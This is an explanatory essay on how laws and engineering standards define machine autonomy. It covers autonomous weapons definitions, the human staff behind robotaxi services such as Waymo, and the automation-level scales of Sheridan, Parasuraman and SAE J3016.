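To fall under a definition, a weapon has to satisfy all of its verbs if they are joined with "and", but only one if they are joined with "or". The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June as S.4697, uses "or". It covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention.

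Some tanks have a sight that finds and labels enemy vehicles while the gunner decides whether to fire. If a definition requires an autonomous weapon to identify "and" engage targets without help, such a tank does not qualify. Changing "and" to "or" would include the tank, because it can identify targets without help. It would also include a heat-seeking missile, because the pilot picks the aircraft but the missile engages it alone.

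The drafters may not have intended this. The bill's next sentence uses "select and engage" again when it adds supervised weapons. Its semi-autonomous category also includes weapons that acquire, track and identify potential targets on their own, so a weapon can be both autonomous and semi-autonomous. This overlap matters little within the bill, because its main safety duties apply to both categories whenever the weapon uses AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. It would cause problems if another law used the definition to restrict only autonomous weapons.

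The weakness of "and" is that an army could have an operator merely click to confirm each identification, then argue that the weapon no longer performs all three functions by itself. Partly for this reason, Sari urged the UN group in August 2026 to drop "identify" and read "select" as including it. The group kept all three verbs.

### "Capable of", "loss of life" and "operating together"

The UN group's final text covers a combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". According to in den Bosch's recorded reading, only capability matters, not the purpose the system was designed for or its primary function. The group considered wording about purpose and did not adopt it. An air-defence system therefore seems to stay in the category even when its crew switches to a mode in which they approve each launch, because it could still identify,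 select and engage targets without them.

A late addition to the final text requires an engagement "in a way that results in loss of life", but the same reading limits its effect. South Korea had proposed similar words, and New Zealand cautioned that they could make the category too narrow. Because "capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, a system is covered if it can engage targets in a way that kills, even if it usually doesn't. An interceptor that destroys unmanned missiles usually kills nobody, but it can often shoot down an airliner too, so it remains covered.

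A third change may have widened the category. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final wording is "operating together". Den Bosch thinks the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the older wording, a military weather station was clearly not part of a weapon if it sent data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The new wording might make sensors and computers in a loose network count as parts of a weapon because they can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to include them in their legal reviews of new weapons.

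SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reads an earlier draft as excluding AI decision-support systems, which help people decide what to attack. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza. The final text probably also excludes them when a person makes the decision after reading the software's recommendation, but it covers software that sends its recommendation straight to a launcher.

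### Two narrow definitions

For some years, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter test. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft said an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction", meaning that it could grasp what a commander wanted and choose a way to achieve it. On that basis the ministry could declare in 2017 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, although Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government align its definition with those of other countries. In 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had chosen not to adopt a working definition.

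Machines seemed far from meeting the British test when it was written. They seem closer now that a coding agent can turn a loosely worded request into a plan. But "understanding" is hard to test, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the same weapon passes.

China set a different kind of high bar in a paper to the UN group in April 2018. The paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

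- It carries enough force to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it after it starts.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

An air-defence system with an off switch fails the third test, and one that fires only at objects matching a profile fails the fourth. The table compares how an air-defence system is classified under all six definitions in two modes. In the first mode, the system fires unless the crew stop it, and in the second, it waits for their approval.

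| Definition | Fires unless stopped | Waits for approval | Words that decide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Arguable | "Can" concerns ability, but the semi-autonomous category depends on intended use |
| ICRC | Covered | Probably not covered | "Without human intervention" |
| UN experts' final text | Covered | Covered | "Capable of" |
| US Senate bill S.4697 | Covered | Covered | "Or": it identifies targets by itself in both modes |
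| British doctrine | Not covered | Not covered | "Understanding" |
| China's 2018 paper | Not covered | Not covered | The impossibility of stopping it |

A narrow definition can be a legitimate choice for a complete ban, where the drafters want to catch only the worst weapons. However, few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target, so banning such weapons would barely restrict armies. The UN text's December 2025 draft instead used a broad definition, prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and regulated the rest. Under these rules, an air-defence system can meet the definition and still be lawful.

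### What the Review Conference decided

The experts' text is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and one subparagraph leaves the definition open to later change. The ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was to decide the next step. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a preparatory meeting in September, where Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

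The treaty's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). On 20 November they decided that the experts should continue drafting until 2028 (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). They left open whether the result should be legally binding, and the experts are to make a recommendation. For now, the obligations of anyone who builds or buys such a weapon come from national rules and the existing laws of war, and the UN text can serve as a guide to what governments may eventually accept.

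### "Varying levels of autonomy" in AI law

Civilian AI laws apply the word "autonomy" to products that few people would call autonomous. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which rules out reading "varying levels" to include none.

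Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can qualify with very little independence. The guidelines exclude systems that people operate manually throughout, but a program that needs a person to type in all its data still qualifies if it then produces a recommendation by itself.

In practice, the requirement to infer excludes far more systems than the requirement of autonomy does. A basic thermostat works without help, but the recital excludes it because it only carries out a rule that people wrote. A coding agent and a robotaxi's driving software both fit the definition. An air-defence system might fit it too, but the Act exempts AI that serves exclusively military purposes.

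Duties under the Act depend mostly on what people use a system for, so more autonomy does not automatically bring more duties. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can count as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" appeared earlier in a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition and put autonomy in a separate sentence, saying that AI systems differ in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment. That sentence describes AI systems but doesn't set a condition for counting as one. A 2024 OECD memorandum explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated work to it. By this definition, a system can be autonomous in a task that people gave it, although this would be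 called automation under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

### Is anyone watching in order to intervene?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines "autonomously" much more exactly. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

Under this test, a Tesla on "Full Self-Driving" does not travel autonomously, however well it drives, because the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Waymo, its remote staff answer questions but do not watch continuously, so a Waymo car would pass. If the company gave those staff a live video feed and a brake button, and told them to brake whenever they saw danger, the car would fail.

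The Act sets two separate conditions for the government to authorise a car as self-driving. The car must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A car designed to be supervised therefore does not qualify just because its drivers tend to stop paying attention. Once an authorised feature is in control, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

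The test does not depend on how often a car requests help. A car that asked for advice at every second junction could still travel "autonomously", provided nobody was watching in order to intervene. Addressing Senator Markey's complaint about dependence on remote staff would require a different rule, perhaps one that made companies report how often their cars request help.

### Defining the machine or the human role

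Most weapons definitions describe what a machine does, while the British test for self-driving cars depends largely on what people are doing. Lawmakers could go further by dropping the word "autonomy" and writing rules only about the human role.

The best argument for defining autonomy by the machine's functions is that a regulator can apply the definition before anyone uses the machine, which is when buyers, export officials and the lawyers who review new weapons need an answer. Engineers can establish on a test range whether a gun can find and fire at aircraft unaided, but not how attentive its crew will be during a night shift. A definition based on the human role is also easier to evade, because an army could put someone in front of a screen and call the weapon supervised.

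The best argument for the human role starts with the laws of war, which place duties on people. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one they judged.

Sari applies these tasks to Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. People decide beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon gathers the signals, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar. A lawyer who has to approve the weapon needs to know exactly how these tasks are divided, which the label "autonomous" doesn't convey. The division will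 change as machines take over more of the work.

The ICRC's position also centres on people, but it is stricter. In its view, only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so they must do so before they activate the weapon, under tight limits on its targets, area and duration. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found it. Taken literally, the ICRC's rule would outlaw every autonomous weapon, which the ICRC does not propose. This objection is strong for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, but weaker for a ship's gun on an empty stretch of sea, whose crew can reasonably judge in advance that anything approaching at a missile's speed is a missile.

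The better drafts combine both methods, using a functional definition to identify the machines that need attention and rules about people to set out what someone must do about them. Sari would keep "select and engage" in the definition to identify those machines. Despite the problem with its "or", the Senate bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements regardless of how much AI contributed, so that duty would rarely depend on whether a particular weapon is autonomous.

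### Questions to ask of a legal definition

1. Is the text in force, and whom does it bind?
2. What follows if a system is covered? A definition that is too broad for a ban may be right for a duty to keep records.
3. Which functions does it list, and does "and" or "or" join them?
4. Does it depend on what the system can do, what its designers intended or what it is doing now? A machine with several modes may get three different answers.
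5. Which human acts count as intervention, and when? Switching a machine on, describing its target and approving its action are separate acts.
6. Whose involvement matters? A rule that mentions only an "operator" may overlook a remote assistant.
7. Where does the system end? The answer may bring in a distant sensor or leave out the staff who keep a vehicle moving.
8. Could someone escape the definition with a cheap change that makes nobody safer, such as an extra button to click?

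## Checking a claim that a system works without people

Makers of cars, robots and software often claim that their products are fully autonomous. Sometimes the claim is true for a narrow task, and sometimes staff the customer never sees do part of the work. To find out which, an investigator has to look for any people involved and ask what would happen if they stopped working.

### Seven myths

The 2013 article by Bradshaw and colleagues that separated self-sufficiency from self-directedness is also a well-known attack on claims of full autonomy. It responded to a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The panel had concluded that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is. Bradshaw and colleagues agreed, and listed seven beliefs that they consider myths:

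1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous.
5. Once a system achieves full autonomy, people no longer need to collaborate with it.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human abilities.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

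Myths 3, 4 and 5 bear most directly on whether a system works without people.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and its situation interact, so a change in any of them can remove it. This matters even when driving technology is sold as a product. Nuro, for example, offers car makers a package of hardware and software called the Nuro Driver. A car maker that buys such a package doesn't get a fixed amount of autonomy, because how much the car can do alone still depends on the roads, the weather and the help available.

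Bradshaw and colleagues reject myth 4 because nothing performs well at every task in every situation, while even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Their example is a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, but who relies on a team, which in turn relies on the rest of the Navy. This is a good argument against using "autonomous" without specifying a task. It doesn't refute a claim such as "this car crosses Phoenix without help", which does specify one. And if relying on anyone rules out autonomy, no person is autonomous either, and the word becomes useless for comparing machines.

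Against myth 5, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that people had crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, Mars rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster robots. That evidence is now old, and it doesn't show that people were needed. A second argument holds up better. People took part because working together was part of the mission, as well as to make up for the machines' weaknesses. A rescue team that sends a robot into a collapsed building wants to see what it finds and adjust the plan, however well the robot climbs stairs. The argument is weaker for routine work, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some factory jobs justify minimal human involvement.

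### Mindell's machines in extreme places

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has worked on undersea robots, makes a similar case from history in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). Oceanographers have explored the seabed with Alvin, a submersible that carries people, with Jason, a robot that a crew steers over a cable, and with the Autonomous Benthic Explorer, which swam untethered. Scientists used these vehicles together, and the newer kinds did not replace the older ones. For instance, they had the untethered robot map an area, then used the map to choose where people should dive.

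Mindell finds the same pattern in the air and in space, and concludes that automation tends to move human work to another place or an earlier time. A Predator drone has no pilot on board, but a crew flies it from the ground, and many other people launch it, repair it and study its video. During the first Moon landing, Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering to avoid a field of boulders while the computer kept the craft stable. Decades later, scientists on Earth planned the daily work of the Mars rovers. Programmers also do some of the work in advance, such as deciding how a robot should avoid a rock months before anyone sees the rock.

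Mindell's cases come mostly from exploration and war, where people often change their minds about what they want a machine to do. For routine transport, a better comparison is an automatic lift, which has no operator and whose passengers rarely think about the mechanic who services it or the person who answers the emergency button. Mindell was also writing before any company offered the public a driverless taxi. Robotaxis have since shown that a car can run on ordinary city streets without a driver, but much of the human work has moved elsewhere, as his history would suggest.

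### A procedure for finding the people

An investigator can look for that work in five steps.

1. Fix the task and its boundaries, including the place, the conditions and what counts as finishing.
2. List what people do before the task, such as setting goals and limits and preparing the machine.
3. List what they do during it, such as advising, monitoring and taking over. Include people who do not work for the company.
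4. List what they do afterwards, such as recovery, repair and review.
5. Suppose that each kind of work stops. Does the system finish the task, stop safely or cause harm, and how soon?

The first step matters because almost any claim becomes true if the maker defines the task narrowly enough. A coding agent may need no human help to turn a request into code that passes its tests. But if the task is to keep a shop's website running, someone still has to decide what to change, review the result and restore the site when a change breaks it. The claim can be honest about the first task, but a buyer who assumes it also covers the second will hire too few people.

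For a robotaxi service, the procedure gives roughly this result:

| When | What people do | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before a trip | Test new software, choose the service area, charge and clean the car; the passenger chooses a destination | Existing software keeps working for a time, but cars soon run out of charge |
| During a trip | Answer the car's questions; police and road workers direct traffic | Many trips finish normally; in others the car has to pull over, waits in traffic or makes a mistake |
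| After a trip or failure | Help passengers, tow and repair cars, investigate crashes, correct the software | Stranded cars stay where they are, and the same faults recur |

California has made some of this work compulsory. According to the California State Assembly (2026), the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued on 28 April 2026 were its most significant update on driverless cars since 2018. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies will have to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. In practice, companies need staff to do this even when every car drives perfectly.

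### What seven companies told the Senate

The best public evidence about what staff do during a driverless trip comes from Senator Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles how often staff help the vehicles, how often that help changes a vehicle's plan, how long a response takes, and whether anyone can drive the vehicles remotely. None disclosed how often their vehicles need help, but their replies allow a comparison on remote driving.

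| Company | Can staff drive a vehicle remotely? | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Give a truck information or advice |
| May Mobility | No | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals |
| Motional | No | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | No | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Take over at 2 mph or less, then drive at up to 10 mph |
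| Waymo | No, with one tool close to the line | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | No | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Tesla told Markey that its staff take direct control only in rare cases, after every other option has failed, for example to move a car that has stopped in an awkward place. A person is driving the car then. Waymo's exception is narrower. Specially trained staff can use a tool Waymo built to prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

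A "no" in the table therefore shows that staff don't steer or brake the vehicle in traffic, but not how often the vehicle would be stuck without them.

### Forty-three cars per person

Waymo also reported that, in February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The number on the road per person was probably lower, because some vehicles would have been charging or under repair.

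The ratio is good evidence that nobody is secretly driving the fleet, because one person cannot steer dozens of cars through traffic at once. It also puts a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then giving about 400,000 rides a week, so this team could spend an average of at most 1 minute and 46 seconds on each ride, including any time spent waiting for requests.

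But the same ratio fits both a car that rarely requests help and one that requests it constantly. If each request took someone 30 seconds to answer, 70 people could answer about 3.5 requests per ride, or one for every three miles the fleet drove. They could also spend most of the shift waiting. An outsider needs three more facts to tell these cases apart.

The first is the frequency of requests. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen considerably over time, but gives neither the earlier rate nor the current one. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. This suggests progress with obstacles, but the figures are shares of all remote interactions, and the total number may have risen.

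Even a published count can mislead if nobody explains what it includes. Markey's office cited a former Waymo operator who reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while the company had reported only 21 "disengagements" of its driving system for all of 2020. The two figures may well refer to different kinds of events.

The time remote help takes to arrive also matters. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares these figures with research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stopped car needs help with traffic cones. The time a person takes to become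 free, look at the scene and answer matters much more, and Waymo puts the average at "a matter of seconds".

A staffing ratio that works well on average, when cars have unrelated problems, can fail when they all have the same problem at once. Suppose a power cut made 1,000 cars in one city request help at the same time, and each answer took 30 seconds. Seventy people would need about seven minutes to clear the queue, and nobody would be free to help cars anywhere else. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a backlog of this kind.

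The last missing fact is the proportion of help sessions that changed a car's driving plan, which Markey asked for and Waymo also withheld as confidential. Waymo says that its cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. It therefore argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the driving system. Waymo is right that the raw number would exaggerate the cars' dependence on people, but the proportion Markey asked for would largely avoid this problem.

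The ratio is also out of date. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in California alone in September, close to the company's worldwide total in February, and that nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. Any future figure for requests should therefore be given both per ride and per mile, because the empty miles would make help look rarer per mile than it is for passengers.

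### Is advice a form of control?

Waymo's main answer to Markey is that its staff advise the car, which remains in control. The car keeps driving while it waits for a reply and avoids collisions without help. In one video Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance, which differs from remote driving.

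This is a convincing account of who is driving, but a less convincing one of who decides. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and stop if a cyclist is in the way. Checking the answer to a question is much harder when the car sent the question because it could not interpret the scene. That may be why the ability to reject advice did not prevent the school bus incident, in which a Waymo car acted on wrong information from a remote assistant. In its February letter, Markey's office wrote that the difference between operating a vehicle and giving it specific directives "can be difficult to discern".

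One way to tell whether a person made a driving decision is to ask what the car would have done if the person had given the opposite answer. If someone confirms that the back seat is clean, the opposite answer would not have changed the driving. If someone tells the car that a lane is open, and the car would otherwise have stayed put, the person made the decision even though the software steered. A company that logs every interaction, as Waymo does, could replay them in simulation to estimate how many changed the driving and how many did not.

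The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from what happens when the connection fails. The companies say their vehicles can then stop safely or pull over by themselves, and they offer this as proof that nobody needs to help with the driving. Markey's office sees the same behaviour as proof that the vehicles rely on people, since a vehicle effectively stops operating until someone can reach it. Both descriptions are accurate if the manoeuvre works, because the car keeps its passenger safe without help but does not complete the trip.

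### When the car does not ask

Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car, so it offers little protection when a car misreads the road and doesn't request help. In one of the incidents that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, a car tried to get around the police. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The officer's intervention was human work during the trip, but a count of Waymo's staff would not include it.

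Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar failures in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway service was returning by late July. In November, the DMV found that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem. It told KQED that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

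The order covers only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timetable. The restriction still appeared to be in place in early December.

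A low rate of requests for help can mean that a car is skilled or that it is overconfident. To tell which, a reader also needs to know how often the cars made a serious mistake without asking for help. Both rates may change as a service grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept meeting situations they had no script for as Waymo expanded to 15 American cities.

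### Machines beyond the reach of help

Spacecraft provide the best evidence against the sceptics, because distance can make human help impossible. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a radio signal took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven. The rover was already on the ground when controllers learned that the descent had begun, so nobody could send it instructions, take control or stop it during the descent. The craft compared photographs of the ground with a stored map and steered toward a safe spot by itself.

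The landing needed a great deal of human work beforehand, when engineers chose the crater, made the map and wrote the software, but none while it happened. A definition that counts the earlier work as involvement in the task is less useful, because people design and build every machine and full autonomy would then be impossible by definition. The Defense Science Board's statement that people supervise all machines "to some degree" is wrong about those seven minutes, unless supervision includes work that people finished before launch.

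NASA's Remote Agent, software designed to run distant spacecraft without waiting for instructions from Earth, provides evidence for both sides. In May 1999 it controlled a probe called Deep Space 1. Controllers gave it goals, and it made and carried out its own plans to meet them. During the first run, a timing error left one part of the software waiting for a signal that never came, and the engine did not shut off when it should have. Engineers on Earth noticed, ended the run and traced the fault. In a second run a few days later, the software met the remaining objectives, which included diagnosing several simulated faults.

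The Remote Agent could run a spacecraft without step-by-step commands, but it needed people to rescue it from a fault it could not recognise. The engineers had time to do so because a probe in nearly empty space can wait for hours. Autonomy in space is poor evidence about autonomy on a freeway, partly because a robotaxi in a live traffic lane can't wait that long for help.

### "No one is driving" and "no one is needed"

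People arguing about driverless cars often confuse the claim that no one is driving with the claim that no one is needed. An inspector can check the first claim by examining the controls to see whether anyone inside or outside the car can steer or brake it, and whether anyone is watching in order to do so. The second claim depends on what happens over thousands of trips, including those that go wrong. Waymo's evidence supports the first claim well for ordinary trips but doesn't establish the second. Waymo's own account of its remote staff, towing and repairs shows that the service as a whole needs people.

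A product's name can make the difference even harder to see. In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had advertised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although drivers had to supervise the car throughout. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to supervise the car. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but delayed suspending Tesla's licences to give the company time to correct the problem. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and was selling the other feature as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV did not impose the suspension.

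Those private cars fail even the first test. Tesla's taxi service in Austin is a different product. The company told Markey that the service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, but when it began, a Tesla employee rode in each car as a safety monitor. A claim that a system works without people should therefore name the product, the date and everyone present.

A city or regulator that doubts such a claim could ask for a trial. For one day in one district, the company would withhold its staff's answers from the cars, with crews standing by to intervene if anyone were in danger. Observers would count the trips that finished, those that ended with the car safely parked, and those that left it blocking a road. The trial would show how much of the ordinary service depends on remote advice, which can't be determined from a staffing ratio, but one day would be too short to reveal rare dangers.

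## Placing a machine on a scale of levels

Engineers often compare machines by how much each one does without people, and many express this as a number. Of the three most discussed scales, one ranks the ways a person and a computer can share a decision, another rates four stages of a task separately, and the third sorts driving features by what they leave to the driver.

### Ten ways to share a decision

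The oldest scale came from underwater engineering. In the 1970s commercial divers were dying at a high rate in the North Sea, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked on the seabed unaided. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the options between human divers and fully independent robots, in which a person directs a machine from a distance and a computer handles part of the job. It listed ten ways to divide a decision between the person and the computer.

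Later writers have reworded the list. The table below paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column applies the list to an air-defence system that has detected an unidentified aircraft.

| Level | What the computer does | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew work out their options and choose one |
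| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every interceptor in range, and the option to hold fire |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends one interceptor |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It launches when an officer presses a button |
| 6 | Gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts | It launches in ten seconds unless an officer cancels |
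| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It launches and tells the crew |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | It launches, and the crew have to check the log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | It launches and chooses whether to tell the crew |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | It launches whatever the crew do |

As the levels rise to 4, the computer does more of the work of choosing an action, but a person still has to act. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a distracted crew doesn't respond, a launch does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. In human oversight terms, the crew moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

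The computer does the same share of the job from level 7 to level 9, but the crew knows less and less about what it does. The scale therefore measures three things in turn: who works out the options, who authorises the action, and who hears about it afterwards. In the original 1978 wording, a computer at level 10 also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale describes authority over a decision fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how difficult the decision is or how well the machine makes it. A basic thermostat belongs at about level 8, because it switches the heating on without approval and residents find out only if they look. An air-defence system that tracks dozens of aircraft but needs permission to fire ranks lower, at level 5.

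### A level for each stage

The air-defence example also shows that one machine can need several ratings. The system may wait for approval before it fires, but it doesn't ask before it points its radar or calculates a flight path. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages and giving each its own level:

1. Gathering information, such as scanning the sky with radar.
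2. Analysing it, such as predicting where an aircraft is heading.
3. Deciding what to do, where the ten-level scale fits best.
4. Acting, which means doing the physical or clerical work that follows a decision.

Their example for the last stage was a photocopier. A person can sort the pages by hand or let the machine sort, collate and staple them, and neither choice affects who decided to make the copies.

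An air-defence system that waits for approval scores high on gathering, analysing and acting, but only 5 on deciding. Software that reads a program, finds a fault and suggests one repair scores high on gathering and analysing, 4 on deciding and nothing on acting. If each of the four stages had ten levels, there would be 10,000 possible profiles. One machine ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every stage and higher on at least one, so many pairs would have no clear order.

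The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate. They would consider how people perform with each combination, how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

The stages are hard to separate in practice. If radar software hides every contact that it considers harmless, the officer who approves a launch sees only the contacts that remain. The software may score 5 for deciding, the third stage, even though it made much of the decision earlier by filtering the contacts. An assessor should therefore check what the machine leaves off the screen before accepting a low score for deciding.

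### What fixes a driving level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, applies only to road vehicles. SAE largely adopted a scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, added a sixth level for cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and published the first edition in January 2014. The level depends on whether a person or the system does each part of the driving, and under what conditions.

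| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who takes over if the feature can't continue? | In what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver does one, feature the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional | Feature | Feature | A person who must be ready | Limited |
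| 4 High | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited |
| 5 Full | Feature | Feature | Feature | Wherever a person could drive |

The scale covers only driving in real time. It excludes choosing a destination and a departure time, so the owner of a Level 5 car could still make all of those decisions.

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 they are still driving, even with their hands in their lap, because the feature may miss a hazard and give no warning. At Level 3 they can look away but must take over when the car signals them to. For example, a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams might reach a crash scene it can't handle. It then signals the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready.

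A Level 4 feature can't rely on anyone responding. If something fails, the feature has to bring the car to what the standard calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. The car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. A city therefore can't tell from the label "Level 4" whether a car in trouble will park at the kerb or block traffic.

Remote staff can also affect the level. In an interview with SAE International, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, discussed a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She would class the car as Level 3 if a remote person steers it past with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself. The standard's own examples are slightly less strict, since a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault stays at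 Level 4 when a remote driver brings it back to the yard. By that reasoning, Tesla's practice of letting staff drive a stuck robotaxi slowly as a last resort is compatible with Level 4 only if the car can always reach safety before they take over.

### The operational design domain

The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the makers designed a feature to work. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a warehouse 30 miles away, by day and on specified roads.

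A feature has a single domain, however many conditions it includes, and all of them must hold at once. If a car's domain is dry freeways in daylight, a wet freeway at noon is outside it. A brief lapse in one condition doesn't always count as leaving the domain. A feature that needs visible lane markings may cross a short worn patch by following a map or the car ahead, and request help only if the markings stay missing.

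How much of the driving a feature does and where it can do it are separate questions, but SAE acknowledges that its standard combines them into one scale for simplicity. Driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades count as Level 4, yet a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore asks writers to state the domain where a feature can operate along with its level.

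Even Level 5 has limits. A Level 5 car may pull over in a blizzard or at a flooded road, because a typical skilled driver could not continue either. It may also stay inside one country for legal or commercial reasons, but not technical ones. A service's domain can therefore depend on law or business as well as technical capability, and a map of where the service operates does not show which of these set the boundary.

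### Why the standard avoids "autonomous"

SAE International's standard avoids the term "autonomous" for several reasons. Robotics researchers once used the word for systems that had the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but as its use spread, it came to mean little more than "automated". Some people now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws apply it from about Level 3 upward. Lawyers also use "autonomy" to mean self-government, but even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands.

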